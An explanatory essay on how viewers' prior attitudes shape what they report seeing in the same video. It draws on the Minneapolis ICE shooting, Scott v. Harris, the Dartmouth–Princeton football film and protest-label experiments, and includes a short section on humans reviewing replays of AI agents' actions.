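# How prior attitudes change what viewers report seeing in the same video

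## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

People who watch the same video often describe what happened differently, and their accounts tend to reflect attitudes they held before watching. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied this with footage of arrests, protests and football games. The effect matters most when a recording serves as evidence, because people who present a video in a dispute usually hope it will settle the matter.

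In a recent example, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in her car in Minneapolis on January 7, 2026. Bystanders filmed the shooting. The fact-checking site FactCheck.org describes the footage in *Politicians Reach Different Conclusions on Minnesota Shooting Video*: one officer reaches for the door handle of an SUV while another walks around to the front, the car backs up and then moves forward, and the officer in front draws his weapon and fires while moving to the side. Those last actions take less than five seconds. Vice President JD Vance said that Good was "trying to ram this guy", while Minneapolis mayor Jacob Frey, who said he had watched the video, described an agent "recklessly using power". The closer of the two early clips showed that the car had not run the agent over, but left it unclear whether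 the car had struck him. Wild and Riess (2026), in *Family of Renee Good sues US government and Trump officials*, reported in October that the family had filed two civil lawsuits, so a court may have to decide what the clips show.

Politicians have reasons to say what they do regardless of what they saw, but the public also split by party. In Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026), a poll of 1,133 registered voters, 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats had seen a video of the shooting, but 77% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats thought the shooting was justified. YouGov (2026) asked more detailed questions a week later, and Republicans and Democrats disagreed about what had happened as well as who was in the right.

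| Statement | Republicans who agreed | Democrats who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Good's car hit an ICE agent | 67% | 13% |
| ICE agents were injured | 54% | 4% |
| Good was trying to run over an agent | 53% | 3% |
| ICE acted unprofessionally | 17% | 90% |

These figures do not show that watching produced the gap, because respondents had seen different clips, some had seen none, and most had presumably heard their own side's account of the shooting before answering the poll. A narrower question is how a prior attitude affects a person who is watching. It might change what the viewer sees, what the viewer concludes from the same sight, or only the answer the viewer gives. A second, practical question is whether footage brings opposed viewers closer together or drives them apart. Both questions now also apply to a newer kind of recording, which shows an AI system that the viewer already trusts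 or distrusts.

### Where two viewers can part

A viewer watching a video looks at part of the screen, perceives what is there, interprets it, remembers it and then decides what to report. A prior attitude could affect any of these steps.

Nobody can watch a car's front wheels and an agent's gun hand at the same moment, so what viewers report depends first on where they look. *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2018) reviews research showing that people do not process everything in their visual field, and that expectations and intentions influence what they take in. A viewer who expects an attack may look at a different part of the picture from one who doesn't.

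Researchers disagree much more about whether attitudes change perception itself. If two viewers fix their eyes on the same gap between bumper and legs, could one have the visual experience of contact and the other of a near miss? In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2015) counted more than 160 papers since 1995 reporting that beliefs, desires or similar states alter what people see, and argued that none gives compelling evidence. They do not count looking elsewhere as such an effect because, like closing one's eyes, it changes the input to vision but not the processing.

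Two people can agree that the car moved forward but interpret the movement differently, as fleeing or attacking, because a camera doesn't record the driver's intention. Memory can then change what a viewer took from the video. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who studies memory, explains in Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts* that people construct a memory from pieces picked up at different times and places, and afterwards cannot easily tell where each piece came from. Someone who watched the clip on Wednesday and heard the vice president on Thursday may by the weekend remember a ramming. Finally, when people report what they saw, they can shade their answers to suit their side or what they think the researcher wants.

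A questionnaire records only the last step of this process, the viewer's answer. One survey asked people who had just watched police footage whether they agreed with the statement "The officer displayed or used a weapon". Viewers who disagreed could have done so for different reasons, which their answers would not reveal. A viewer may never have looked at the officer's hand, or may have looked and taken the object for a flashlight. He may have seen a weapon but decided that a holstered one does not count. He may have forgotten the weapon by the time he was asked, or remembered it but preferred not to help the case against the officer.

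Firestone and Scholl describe experiments in which this ambiguity misled researchers, and the further tests that exposed it. People who threw darts badly at a target later estimated the target to be smaller, which looked like a change in vision. When the same research group told throwers beforehand that the darts were faulty, the link between performance and estimated size vanished. These throwers could blame their misses on the darts instead of the target, so the original effect had been one of judgment. In another case, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. The effect disappeared when experimenters used a cover story that the pack held monitoring equipment, which suggests that earlier participants had guessed the purpose of the study and answered to match.

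Their political example is closer to the Minneapolis dispute. Conservatives rated darkened photographs of Barack Obama as more "representative" of him than lightened ones, and liberals did the reverse. Firestone and Scholl reply with an analogy, not a new experiment: conservatives would probably also prefer a picture of him with horns to one with a halo, and nobody would conclude that they see horns. The critique as a whole establishes that opposed viewers' answers alone cannot show whether they see a disputed event differently, but it does not establish that they have the same visual experience of it.

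### The working vocabulary

A *prior attitude* is a liking, loyalty, trust or distrust that a viewer holds before watching, such as a dislike of ICE. A *prior belief* is the probability the viewer gives to some claim before watching, such as a 10% chance that a driver who pulls away from officers means to hit them. The two usually match, but a defendant's mother may badly want her son to be innocent and still think he is probably guilty. The distinction matters because relying on a prior belief is often sensible when footage is ambiguous, but wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it.

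*Identification* is how far a viewer feels close to, or similar to, a person or group in the footage. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* (2016), a study in the *Yale Law Journal*, measures identification with police by averaging agreement with seven statements. Some are about liking ("You generally like the police officers who work in your neighborhood"), others are about shared background and values, and one is about usually being able to understand why officers act as they do. That last statement is similar to a belief about police conduct, so a high score probably reflects some prior belief as well as warmth.

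*Motivated perception* is the influence of wishes or loyalties on what a person sees or takes in, as when an ICE supporter keeps watching the car and misses the agent stepping aside. *Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one wants to reach, as when a critic of ICE dismisses a clip that hurts her case as too blurry but accepts an equally blurry one that helps it, though she may have seen both perfectly well.

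Researchers also distinguish *factual items*, which are questions about what happened ("Did the car touch the agent?"), from *evaluative items*, which are questions about whether it was right ("Was the shooting justified?"). Seth Stoughton, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, made the same distinction when FactCheck.org asked about the Minneapolis clips. He said viewers may disagree about whether the agent stood in front of the car or next to it, and even those who agree on that may disagree about whether deadly force was appropriate. Much of the research focuses on factual items because disagreement on them is more surprising than disagreement on evaluative items, which can come from different values alone.

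The border is not sharp, though. "The citizen complied with the police officer's requests" is a factual item in the *Yale Law Journal* study, but viewers have to decide how much grumbling and delay still counts as compliance. In the YouGov poll, whether Good was trying to run over an agent is a matter of fact, but viewers have to infer it. Answers about injuries may depend more on news reports than on anything visible in the video.

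### Naive realism, and why video encourages it

People who disagree about a video rarely attribute the disagreement to one of the stages above and more often conclude that the other side is biased. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004), in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, trace this to naive realism, the conviction that one sees things as they are. Someone with that conviction expects other reasonable, attentive people with the same information to see the same thing. When they don't, the person attributes the difference to the others' character or to a bias that distorts their view, rather than to the event. Introspection does little to correct this. People who look inward for signs of bias in a judgment find only what seem to be good reasons, and they trust their own introspection far more than anyone else's.

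A naive realist may be right about the event, but is wrong to rule out that someone else could have watched carefully and honestly and given a different account.

Video makes that easier to rule out. Neal Feigenson, a law professor at Quinnipiac University, told Scientific American that people intuitively believe video shows them the objective reality of what it depicts. Video also removes an innocent explanation for disagreement, because people who have watched the same file can't suppose, as witnesses on a street corner can, that the other person had a bad angle or arrived late. The US Supreme Court's majority had this confidence in video in *Scott v. Harris*, a 2007 case about a police chase. It was "happy to allow the videotape to speak for itself," although a dissenting justice thought the tape supported the other side.

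Jones and colleagues measured some of these beliefs directly. In two experiments, with 84 and 203 participants, they asked people to imagine crimes witnessed by themselves, by an average American and by an average police officer, first live and then again on a recording. On nine-point scales of how objectively each observer would understand the event, participants rated themselves above the average American by about a third of a point in the first experiment and two thirds in the second. In the second experiment, their rating of their own understanding rose from 5.44 for the live event to 6.36 with video. This rise is weaker evidence of trust in video than it appears, because the recording was always a second viewing, which ought to help anyone, and no participant actually watched a crime. The larger group also had some doubts about footage, estimating on average that video gives a conclusive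 account in about 63% of cases.

### Recordings of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking and typing on a computer. A replay is a recording of those actions that a person can review afterwards. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a replay includes screenshots with navigation controls, a log of each action's type, screen position and time, and a transcript that includes the agent's reasoning messages. Unlike a bystander's video, such a replay shows events as stills with gaps between them and includes the agent's own commentary.

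Microsoft expects operations, security and compliance teams to use these records. After an unexpected update, for instance, a team may need to find out whether the agent misread the screen, clicked the wrong control or ran into a hidden pop-up. The company promises that replay and logs show "exactly what the agent saw and did", and people generally place the same confidence in video. The reviewer has to decide whether the run followed the instruction and, if not, where it went wrong. That can be hard even for a reviewer with no feelings about the agent. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for automated judges of such runs, distinguishes ending a run properly from completing the task correctly, since a plausible output can still violate the instruction. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished runs that contained errors, and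 detected the errors better when they also had a graph of the agent's steps. The way a record presents a run therefore affects what a reviewer catches, even apart from the reviewer's trust or distrust of the agent.

### Two ways to study the effect

In a measured-attitude study, researchers show everyone the same video and compare people whose existing attitudes differ. In the *Yale Law Journal* study, 1,361 US adults rated the seven statements about police and then watched three clips of arrests. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026) applies the same logic to still images, using about 82,000 ratings by 5,575 US adults. It finds that the violence people perceive in protest pictures depends substantially on their political and social identity.

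A study of this kind can show that people who watched the same footage disagree about what they saw and that their disagreement correlates with their prior attitudes, but not that those attitudes caused it. People who distrust the police may also have had more encounters with officers, live in different places and know more about how a particular hold affects breathing. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, but there will always be some they did not measure.

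A label experiment avoids this problem by showing everyone the same footage and randomly varying what they are told about who or what is in it. *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* describes one that Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and colleagues ran with film of a protest. Viewers' cultural values and the message they believed the demonstrators were promoting together influenced how obstructive and threatening the protest seemed to them. Because the labels are assigned at random, a reliable difference between the groups must come from the label.

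A label can change viewers' expectations as well as stir their loyalty. If researchers tell viewers that a driver has rammed police cars before, even a viewer with no stake would read an ambiguous swerve differently, and would be right to. A label effect on its own therefore cannot show whether a wish or a prior belief caused it. Combining the designs, as Kahan and colleagues did by measuring viewers' values and varying the label, reveals more. If one label leads one camp to report more shoving and the opposing camp to report less, viewers are not all using the label as information in the same way. Even then, the two camps may hold different beliefs about how such protesters usually behave. And as long as viewers only fill in a questionnaire at the end, neither design shows whether they diverged while looking, interpreting or answering.

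## Surveys that showed real footage to people with different attitudes

The best-known early study used a football film. In 1951 Dartmouth and Princeton played a rough game in which Princeton's star left with a broken nose and a Dartmouth player broke his leg, and people on the two campuses argued afterwards about who had played dirty. The psychologists Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril showed students at both colleges the same film and asked them to mark every infraction as they watched. *They Saw a Game* (1954) reported that Princeton students marked an average of 9.8 infractions by the Dartmouth team, while Dartmouth students marked 4.3. The two groups marked similar numbers of infractions by the Princeton team, with Princeton students averaging 4.2 and Dartmouth students 4.4.

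Students marked the fouls while watching the film, so fading memory can't explain the gap. But calling a foul takes judgment, and a Dartmouth student who marked few fouls may have seen every hit and thought most were legal. Princeton students had also heard a lot about Dartmouth's conduct before they saw the film, which gave them a reason besides loyalty to look for fouls by Dartmouth.

### The chase and the Supreme Court

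Judges' disagreement about the police footage in *Scott v. Harris* led law professors Kahan, Hoffman and Braman to show it to members of the American public for their 2009 paper, *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*

Just before 11 p.m. on March 29, 2001, police clocked Victor Harris driving 73 miles per hour in a 55 zone on a two-lane highway outside Atlanta. When they tried to stop him, he sped away. Officer Timothy Scott joined the pursuit without knowing why the other officers were chasing Harris. The chase passed through an empty shopping-mall parking lot, returned to the road at more than 85 miles per hour, and covered about nine miles in six minutes. Scott had permission to use a technique that makes a fleeing car spin to a stop, but he had no training in it and decided he was going too fast to try. Instead, he drove straight into Harris's rear bumper. Harris's car went down an embankment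 and crashed, breaking his neck and paralyzing all four limbs.

Harris sued, arguing that Scott had violated the Fourth Amendment by using unreasonable force. Scott asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a court may grant only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. At that stage judges normally interpret disputed facts in favour of the party who wants the trial, here Harris. The district court and the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals did so and ruled that a jury should hear the case. According to the appeals court, the roads were mostly empty, and Harris had kept control of his car, slowed for turns and intersections, usually signalled, and not run anyone off the road.

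In 2007 the US Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, described a car swerving around more than a dozen others at night, crossing the double yellow line and running several red lights, in a chase "of the most frightening sort". He called the lower court's version a "visible fiction" that no reasonable jury could believe. The Court posted the recording on its website for anyone who doubted his account.

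Justice John Paul Stevens had watched the same recording, and wrote in dissent that it "actually confirms, rather than contradicts" what the lower courts had found. He suggested that his colleagues might have reacted more calmly if they had learned to drive when people routinely pulled into the oncoming lane to pass on two-lane roads. Earlier, at oral argument, Justice Stephen Breyer had described Harris weaving between oncoming cars and asked whether he was supposed to pretend he hadn't seen it. Harris's lawyer, Craig Jones, answered, "Well, I didn't see that."

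Much of what the two sides wrote can be true at once, since a driver can swerve around a dozen cars and signal while doing it. The judges disagreed partly about which details mattered and partly about how dangerous those details made the driving, which is not directly visible on video the way a red light is.

### How 1,350 Americans judged the tape

Kahan and his co-authors pointed out that nobody can test Stevens's claim just by watching the tape, because viewers learn only what they themselves see in it. So they showed it to about 1,350 US adults, drawn at random in autumn 2007 from an online panel of some 40,000. Respondents first read a list of facts that both sides accepted, including how fast Harris had driven, that nobody had reported his car stolen, that Scott knew ramming it could kill Harris, and that Harris was left paralysed. They then watched about six minutes of footage, as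 jurors would. The researchers had spliced it together from the cameras of the two pursuing cars so that viewers always saw the chase from the car in front. The footage was in colour and had sound, and shortly before the crash viewers heard a dispatcher say "take him out".

Respondents then rated four statements on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement: that Harris's driving put the public at great risk of death, that it put the police at such risk, that the chase was not worth the danger to the public given that officers could have tried to arrest him later, and that the danger he posed justified Scott's decision to end the chase in a way that put Harris's own life at risk. They also said whether the police or Harris was more at fault for the risk to the public.

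The researchers also had measures of each respondent's values from surveys several weeks earlier. These used two scales, neither of which mentioned the police. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, and people scored as hierarchical if they agreed, for example, that many social problems come from the decline of the traditional family. The other ran from communitarian to individualist and included the statement that too many people expect society to do things for them that they should do for themselves.

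Kahan and colleagues expected these values to matter because of a theory they call cultural cognition, which holds that people fit their beliefs about what is dangerous to their values. People tend to believe that activities they consider noble are safe and that those they consider base are harmful. A hierarchical viewer who resents Harris for defying the police would find his driving more dangerous, while an egalitarian viewer angry at the police would find the pursuit more dangerous. A related idea, *identity-protective cognition*, supplies a motive. People who give up a belief their friends share may lose those friends' company, or may have to conclude that people they identify with are fools, so they handle evidence in ways that protect the belief. Kahan and colleagues inferred both processes from who disagreed with whom in the survey, without observing either directly.

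Most viewers sided with the Court. About 75% agreed that Harris's driving justified deadly force, and 74% thought Harris was more at fault than the police. Viewers were more evenly divided on whether the chase was worth the risk, with 45% saying it was not. The size of the differences between groups depended heavily on the question.

| Average answer, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The chase was not worth the danger | Deadly force was justified |
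|---|---|---|---|
| Black / white | 4.42 / 5.03 | 3.87 / 3.04 | 3.51 / 4.55 |
| Democrats / Republicans | 4.85 / 5.14 | 3.55 / 2.70 | 4.07 / 4.82 |
| Liberals / conservatives | 4.74 / 5.15 | 3.45 / 2.87 | 4.01 / 4.80 |
| Egalitarian / hierarchical | 4.90 / 5.05 | 3.52 / 2.84 | 4.14 / 4.73 |

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the average Black respondent was undecided on deadly force, while every other group in the table leaned towards approval. The gap between Black and white respondents is the largest in the last column, but Black respondents made up 6% of the sample, or about 80 people. The egalitarian and hierarchical groups are the two halves of the sample, so both include many people with moderate views.

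Stevens's own explanation did not fare well. Respondents over 53 were somewhat less willing than those under 37 to approve of the chase and the ramming, but they saw no less danger in Harris's driving. (Stevens, who was 87, had learned to drive long before most of them.)

### Four imaginary jurors

These traits occur in combination in real people, so the researchers wanted to know how people with particular combinations would answer. They fitted models that predict each answer from 17 characteristics, including race, income, region, party and the two value scales. They then invented four jurors, each with a value on every characteristic, and predicted their answers with a program called Clarify. The program repeats the calculation, typically a thousand times, varying the model's coefficients within their margins of error. The average of the runs is the prediction, and their spread shows how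 uncertain it is.

Ron is a wealthy white conservative from Arizona, in the top quarter of the population for both hierarchy and individualism. Linda is a Black liberal Democrat from Pennsylvania who earns about $25,000 and is as egalitarian and communitarian as Ron is hierarchical and individualistic. Bernie is a white professor in Vermont with strongly egalitarian views, and Pat is average in everything, including gender. The models predict that 87% of people like Ron would call the ramming justified, compared with 78% of people like Pat, 42% of people like Bernie and about 35% of people like Linda. The predicted gap over blame is wider, with 94% of people like Ron and 29% of people like Linda putting more fault on Harris than on the police.

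These figures are weaker evidence than the averages in the table. The model predicts Linda's answers by adding up the separate effects of being Black, egalitarian, poor and from the Northeast, but probably few of the 80 or so Black respondents had all four traits. If egalitarian values matter less to Black viewers than to white ones, for instance, the prediction will be wrong. The margins of error are also wide: the estimate that 33% of Lindas would disagree strongly that force was justified could be off by 11 points either way.

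### Danger, fault and force

In the same models, with other characteristics held constant, each step up the hierarchy scale multiplied the odds of a more approving answer about deadly force by about 1.6, and the odds of blaming Harris more by about 1.5. For danger to the public, the multiplier was only 1.1, which could easily be chance. Individualism made no reliable difference to any answer after the same adjustment. Race predicted perceived danger to the public, but it predicted blame about twice as strongly.

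This pattern fits the authors' theory. They think viewers disagree most about whether the police made things safer or more dangerous because that question bears most directly on whether people in authority deserve trust. A simpler explanation fits equally well. Hierarchical and egalitarian viewers may have seen nearly the same driving but applied different standards for when the police may ram a car. Those standards are part of what the hierarchy scale is meant to measure, so it is not very surprising that scores on the scale are linked to answers about force.

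Even together, the 17 characteristics predict any one person's answers poorly. The reported pseudo-R², an estimate of how much of the variation in respondents' underlying opinions a model accounts for, was 0.04 for danger to the police, 0.06 for danger to the public, 0.11 for force and 0.14 for fault. Figures near 1 would be unrealistic, because answers to single survey questions always contain a lot of noise. Still, the models left most of the disagreement about this tape unexplained.

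### Was there a reasonable juror who disagreed?

The law professor Orin Kerr criticized a draft of the study in a blog post called *"Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe," And Whose Version of the Fourth Amendment?*. He read the Court's rule as depending on whether this was a dangerous high-speed chase that threatened bystanders' lives. If it was, the officer could lawfully end it by force. In Kerr's view, the rule did not ask whether the chase was worth it or who was more to blame, though the study did. Respondents in the draft rated the danger to the public at an average of 5.06 out of 6 and the danger to the police at 4.67, and about seven in ten Lindas agreed that the public was in danger. Kerr concluded that Scalia had very likely been right about reasonable jurors.

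Kerr disclosed that he had worked on the case for Scott. Kahan had also been involved, representing a group of local and state governments that filed a brief on Scott's side.

In the published article, Kahan and colleagues defend the wider set of questions. Scalia's opinion weighed the "relative culpability" of Harris and the police, and Justices Breyer and Ginsburg, who joined it, each wrote that the outcome depended on the facts of the particular chase. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that the opinion is ambiguous about which of these facts a jury would have had to decide.

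Their main argument, though, is about who the dissenters are. Almost any case will have a few potential jurors who see it oddly, and judges can safely ignore them. If a video shows a shopper tripping on his own untied shoelace, for example, nobody's values are at stake. In *Scott*, by contrast, the people who disagreed tended to share experiences and commitments, and the Court told them that only an unreasonable person could think as they did. The authors suggest that a judge who is about to decide such a case without a jury should picture the jurors who would object. If those jurors form a recognisable group, she should let a jury hear the case or find some other ground for the ruling. The authors accept that the Court might have reached the same result on other grounds, such as the risk of encouraging drivers to flee.

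A sizeable minority is some evidence against the claim that "no reasonable jury" could reject the use of force. If 26% of the public rejects it, a randomly chosen jury of twelve will include at least one such person about 97% of the time. This calculation covers only first reactions, and the authors stress that their survey does not predict a verdict, because real jurors hear lawyers and other evidence and then deliberate. A survey also cannot settle what makes a juror reasonable.

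Kerr's point still somewhat weakens the claim that dissenters form a group with a shared outlook. The model for the average American predicts that only about 12% will disagree about danger to the public, and values do not reliably predict who they will be. The claim is therefore weakest for the fact that, in his reading, decided the case. It is stronger for Black viewers, who did see less danger, and stronger still if the jury's task included judging blame.

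Neither side's argument shows that viewers saw different things, because none of the five questions is about anything directly visible, such as whether Harris braked at a particular light. Even the question about a "great risk of death" requires viewers to imagine collisions that did not happen.

### Questions about what was on the screen

The arrest-video study in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?* came closer to asking about visible events. It reanalysed a survey in fifteen American cities that other researchers had run for a different purpose. Respondents watched three clips from police car cameras in random order. In one, a white man is rude and refuses instructions until an officer restrains him. In another, a Black man starts a physical fight with two white officers. In the third, a white officer questions a shirtless Black man, who is polite but confused, and eventually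 leads him away in handcuffs.

After each clip, viewers rated factual statements, such as that the officer had threatened to use force or had used insulting language. They also rated how fairly the officer had treated the man, and whether the officer had behaved appropriately overall or deserved punishment. To check that the factual statements were in fact factual, a coder who did not know the study's purpose rated each one on a scale from completely objective to completely subjective, and placed all of them on the objective side.

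Viewers who identified more with the police gave answers more favourable to the officer on all three kinds of question and for all three clips. Identification and answers were both scored from 1 to 7. Each extra point of identification was associated with a shift of 0.14 points on the factual items for the first two clips and 0.09 for the clip of the confused man. The shifts were larger for fairness (0.21 to 0.24) and mostly larger still for the overall verdict on the officer (0.19 to 0.32). For the fight, the predicted difference between viewers at opposite ends of the identification scale is about 0.8 points on the facts and 1.9 points on the verdict.

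As in *Scott*, viewers disagreed more when the questions moved from events to verdicts, but this time there was also a small, reliable gap on the factual items. The reported models average several statements, some of which use words that are open to interpretation, such as "complied." The average doesn't show how much of the gap came from those statements and how much from the one about a weapon. The study also compares viewers with one another and not with the clips, so it can show that supporters and critics of the police described an arrest differently, but not which group described it better.

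Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, checked viewers' answers against the footage. They asked 351 Americans whom they had supported in the 2016 election, then showed them an 87-second montage of the Women's March on Washington, the largely peaceful protest held the day after Donald Trump's first inauguration. Participants then estimated how many times they had seen each of fifteen things. Two raters had reviewed the video and found that eleven of the fifteen never appeared. Nine of those eleven would have reflected badly on the marchers, and the other two, pets and signs with cartoons, were neutral.

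| Share who reported seeing something that was not in the video | Trump supporters (109) | Others (242) |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking windows | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| Burning things | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Fights or brawls | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Misspelled signs | 36.7% | 20.3% |
| People wearing masks | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Pets or animals | 13.8% | 13.2% |
| Signs with cartoons | 56.5% | 57.0% |

Trump supporters were more likely to report seeing the first four of these and exposed breasts. The differences for masks, marijuana and signs saying "burn it down!" were too small to rule out chance. For Mexican flags, whether chance could be ruled out depended on the statistical test.

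The neutral items are the best feature of the design because they help rule out two other explanations. If Trump supporters had watched less carefully or tended to answer yes, they should also have reported more cartoons and pets, and they did not. Both groups were about equally poor at reporting things that were in the video. It showed more than 100 of the pink hats that became the march's emblem, but Trump supporters estimated 17 on average and everyone else estimated 22.

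The most striking result comes from a small number of viewers, however. About 15 Trump supporters and 13 other viewers said they had seen someone break a window, while 86% of Trump supporters correctly said that nobody had. Asking viewers how often they saw people burning things also suggests that somebody burned something. A viewer who can't remember may guess from what he thinks such protests are usually like, and he can type "2" in the box for broken windows without remembering any. Hennessey and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may also have reported misbehaviour to express their politics.

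The authors also propose a feedback loop, in which partisans remember bad behaviour that did not happen, judge the protest extreme because of it, and so become more opposed to the movement. Trump supporters' support for the movement was 1.29 points lower on a five-point scale, and the authors estimate that this process accounts for only about 0.04 of that. The estimate assumes that the false memories came first, but someone who already thinks a movement extreme may, because of that view, remember broken windows that were not there.

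Every participant saw a liberal protest, so the study could not test whether liberals would make the same kind of error about a conservative one. The authors expect they would, and cite a meta-analysis that found nearly equal partisan bias among liberals and conservatives.

### Careful thinkers, and what correlation leaves open

In *Everybody has an Angle*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Ottawa, Korva (2022) studied how 330 participants judged a police use of force that was staged with actors and recorded by a body camera, a security camera and a bystander's camera. Participants' existing attitudes about the police and the legal system guided their judgments, and the camera angle made no general difference. Participants with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, were more likely than others to judge the scene in line with their attitudes.

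This counts against the idea that carelessness is the main cause, but it does not show that careful thinkers were defending a side, because Korva's result is compatible with two explanations. People who enjoy thinking may have worked out a more definite view of how the police behave, and may apply it more consistently to a new case. Or they may just enjoy finding reasons for what they already believe, which is closer to what the theory of identity-protective cognition predicts.

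The surveys guard against the possibility that watching a clip changed the attitudes people reported, such as dislike of the police, rather than the attitudes changing what they reported seeing. In the *Scott* study, researchers surveyed people's values weeks before showing them the tape. In the arrest-video study, researchers randomly assigned people to answer the questions about police before or after the clips, and the results were the same either way.

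These surveys do much less to address causes that attitudes and answers might share. Kahan and colleagues predicted that Black viewers would side with Harris partly because they were more likely to have had bad encounters with the police, or to know people who had. Such encounters give a viewer information as well as a loyalty. In the arrest-video study, Black viewers described the events in both clips of Black men less favourably to the officers, and blamed the officers more for the fight, than other viewers who identified with the police to the same degree. That pattern held on only three of six measures, and the article's interpretation is cautious, but it suggests that something besides identification influenced their answers, perhaps experience of how such encounters tend to go.

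The same may be true of the *Scott* results. The paper reports no survey question about how often police chases kill bystanders, or how often drivers who flee turn out to have committed a serious crime. Hierarchical and egalitarian viewers may well hold different beliefs about both, and either belief would affect whether they thought ramming Harris was worth the risk. The tape does not show what would have happened if the police had let him go, so viewers could not settle the question by watching it.

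## Experiments that changed the label and kept the footage

Surveys of people who watched the same footage cannot separate the effect of an attitude from the effects of whatever tends to come with it. Label experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what each viewer is told about the footage. If a third of the volunteers have had a bad encounter with an officer, random assignment will spread those people roughly evenly between the groups, along with traits that nobody thought to measure. Any difference between the groups' reports must then come from the label or from chance. Researchers can do this with any footage that fits more than one description, and some now do it with the behaviour of AI systems.

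Chance tends to produce larger differences between small groups of viewers than between large ones. If the label has no effect, a gap of 20 percentage points in the share who answer yes is unremarkable with 25 people in each group, while a gap of five points would be rare with 1,000 in each. Several of the classic experiments had fewer than 30 people in each group.

Researchers can randomly assign the label a viewer sees, but they can't randomly assign the viewer's values. The label's effect among egalitarian viewers, or among hierarchical ones, is therefore causal. If the two groups respond differently to the same label, that difference could still come from something else that separates them, such as age or religion.

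### One demonstration, two causes

In *‘They Saw a Protest’*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned labels and also measured participants' values. About 200 US adults from a demographically diverse panel played jurors in a lawsuit. As Kahan explains in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the researchers told them that demonstrators were suing the police for breaking up a protest. The police said the demonstrators had threatened bystanders and kept them out of a building, while the demonstrators said they had only chanted and made peaceful comments. The jurors had to decide which account the video supported, under a law against obstructing, intimidating or threatening people who want to enter or leave a building.

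Half the jurors were told that the demonstrators opposed abortion and were standing outside an abortion clinic. The other half were told that the demonstrators were students outside a campus recruitment centre, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay and lesbian people from the US military.

The film had to be believable under both descriptions, which was difficult because people at one kind of protest tend to look very different from people at the other. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, Kahan recalls that the team could find no stock footage that would pass for both. Then members of the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for its anti-gay demonstrations, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the winter of 2009 and drew counter-demonstrators. The researchers made their film from 90 minutes of footage, and a test audience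 of judges and lawyers believed whichever description they heard.

The researchers used the two value scales from the *Scott* study to sort viewers into four groups. They expected viewers to report more obstruction when the protesters' cause conflicted with the viewers' own outlook.

| Share who saw the protesters blocking pedestrians | Told it was an abortion clinic | Told it was a recruitment centre |
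|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarians | 39% | 74% |
| Hierarchical individualists | 62% | 83% |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 56% | 35% |
| Egalitarian individualists | 76% | 45% |

Egalitarian individualists were 37 percentage points more likely than hierarchical communitarians to see blocking at the "clinic", and 29 points less likely to see it at the "recruitment centre". The other two groups also moved in opposite directions, though by less. Most hierarchical individualists saw blocking under either label. Kahan and colleagues found similar patterns in the jurors' verdicts and in their answers to other factual questions, including whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces.

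The label moved every group by at least 21 points, but a simple average of the four groups gives 58% for the clinic and 59% for the recruitment centre. An experimenter who had not measured viewers' values might therefore have concluded that the label made no difference.

These percentages are imprecise, however, because each describes only about 25 people if the 200 or so viewers divided evenly. The true shift among hierarchical communitarians could then be anywhere from about 9 to 61 points, and chance alone could account for either of the 21-point shifts on its own. The evidence that the groups moved in opposite directions is stronger. Changing the label changed the gap between hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists by 66 points, give or take about 36.

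So viewers did not all take the label as the same hint about how rowdy such protesters usually are, though egalitarian and hierarchical viewers may have held opposite beliefs about that. An egalitarian who remembers news of blockaded abortion clinics might expect anti-abortion protesters to block the entrance, while a hierarchical viewer who knows such protesters from church might expect them to pray.

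The label also changed who the pedestrians were, as well as the protesters' message. They were students interested in military service in one version and visitors to an abortion clinic in the other. A viewer might sincerely think that it takes less to obstruct a frightened patient than a prospective recruit. That kind of judgment could affect answers about "blocking" more than answers about whether protesters "screamed in the face" of pedestrians.

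Jurors also knew before they watched which facts would decide the lawsuit, so anyone who wanted the protesters to win knew which answers would help. Kahan writes that people are "unconsciously motivated" to see threats and obstruction when protesters express ideas that offend them. Answers given afterwards can't show whether this motivation was unconscious, or whether viewers had watched different people in the crowd. Other researchers have studied where viewers look by randomly assigning them to teams and tracking their eyes.

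### Expectations without a side to take

Viewers may also report different things when they have no stake in the answer. In *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, Darley and Gross (1983) asked Princeton students to judge the academic ability of Hannah, a nine-year-old girl. The students thought that they were testing an evaluation form for teachers and that they had picked Hannah's tape at random from a large file.

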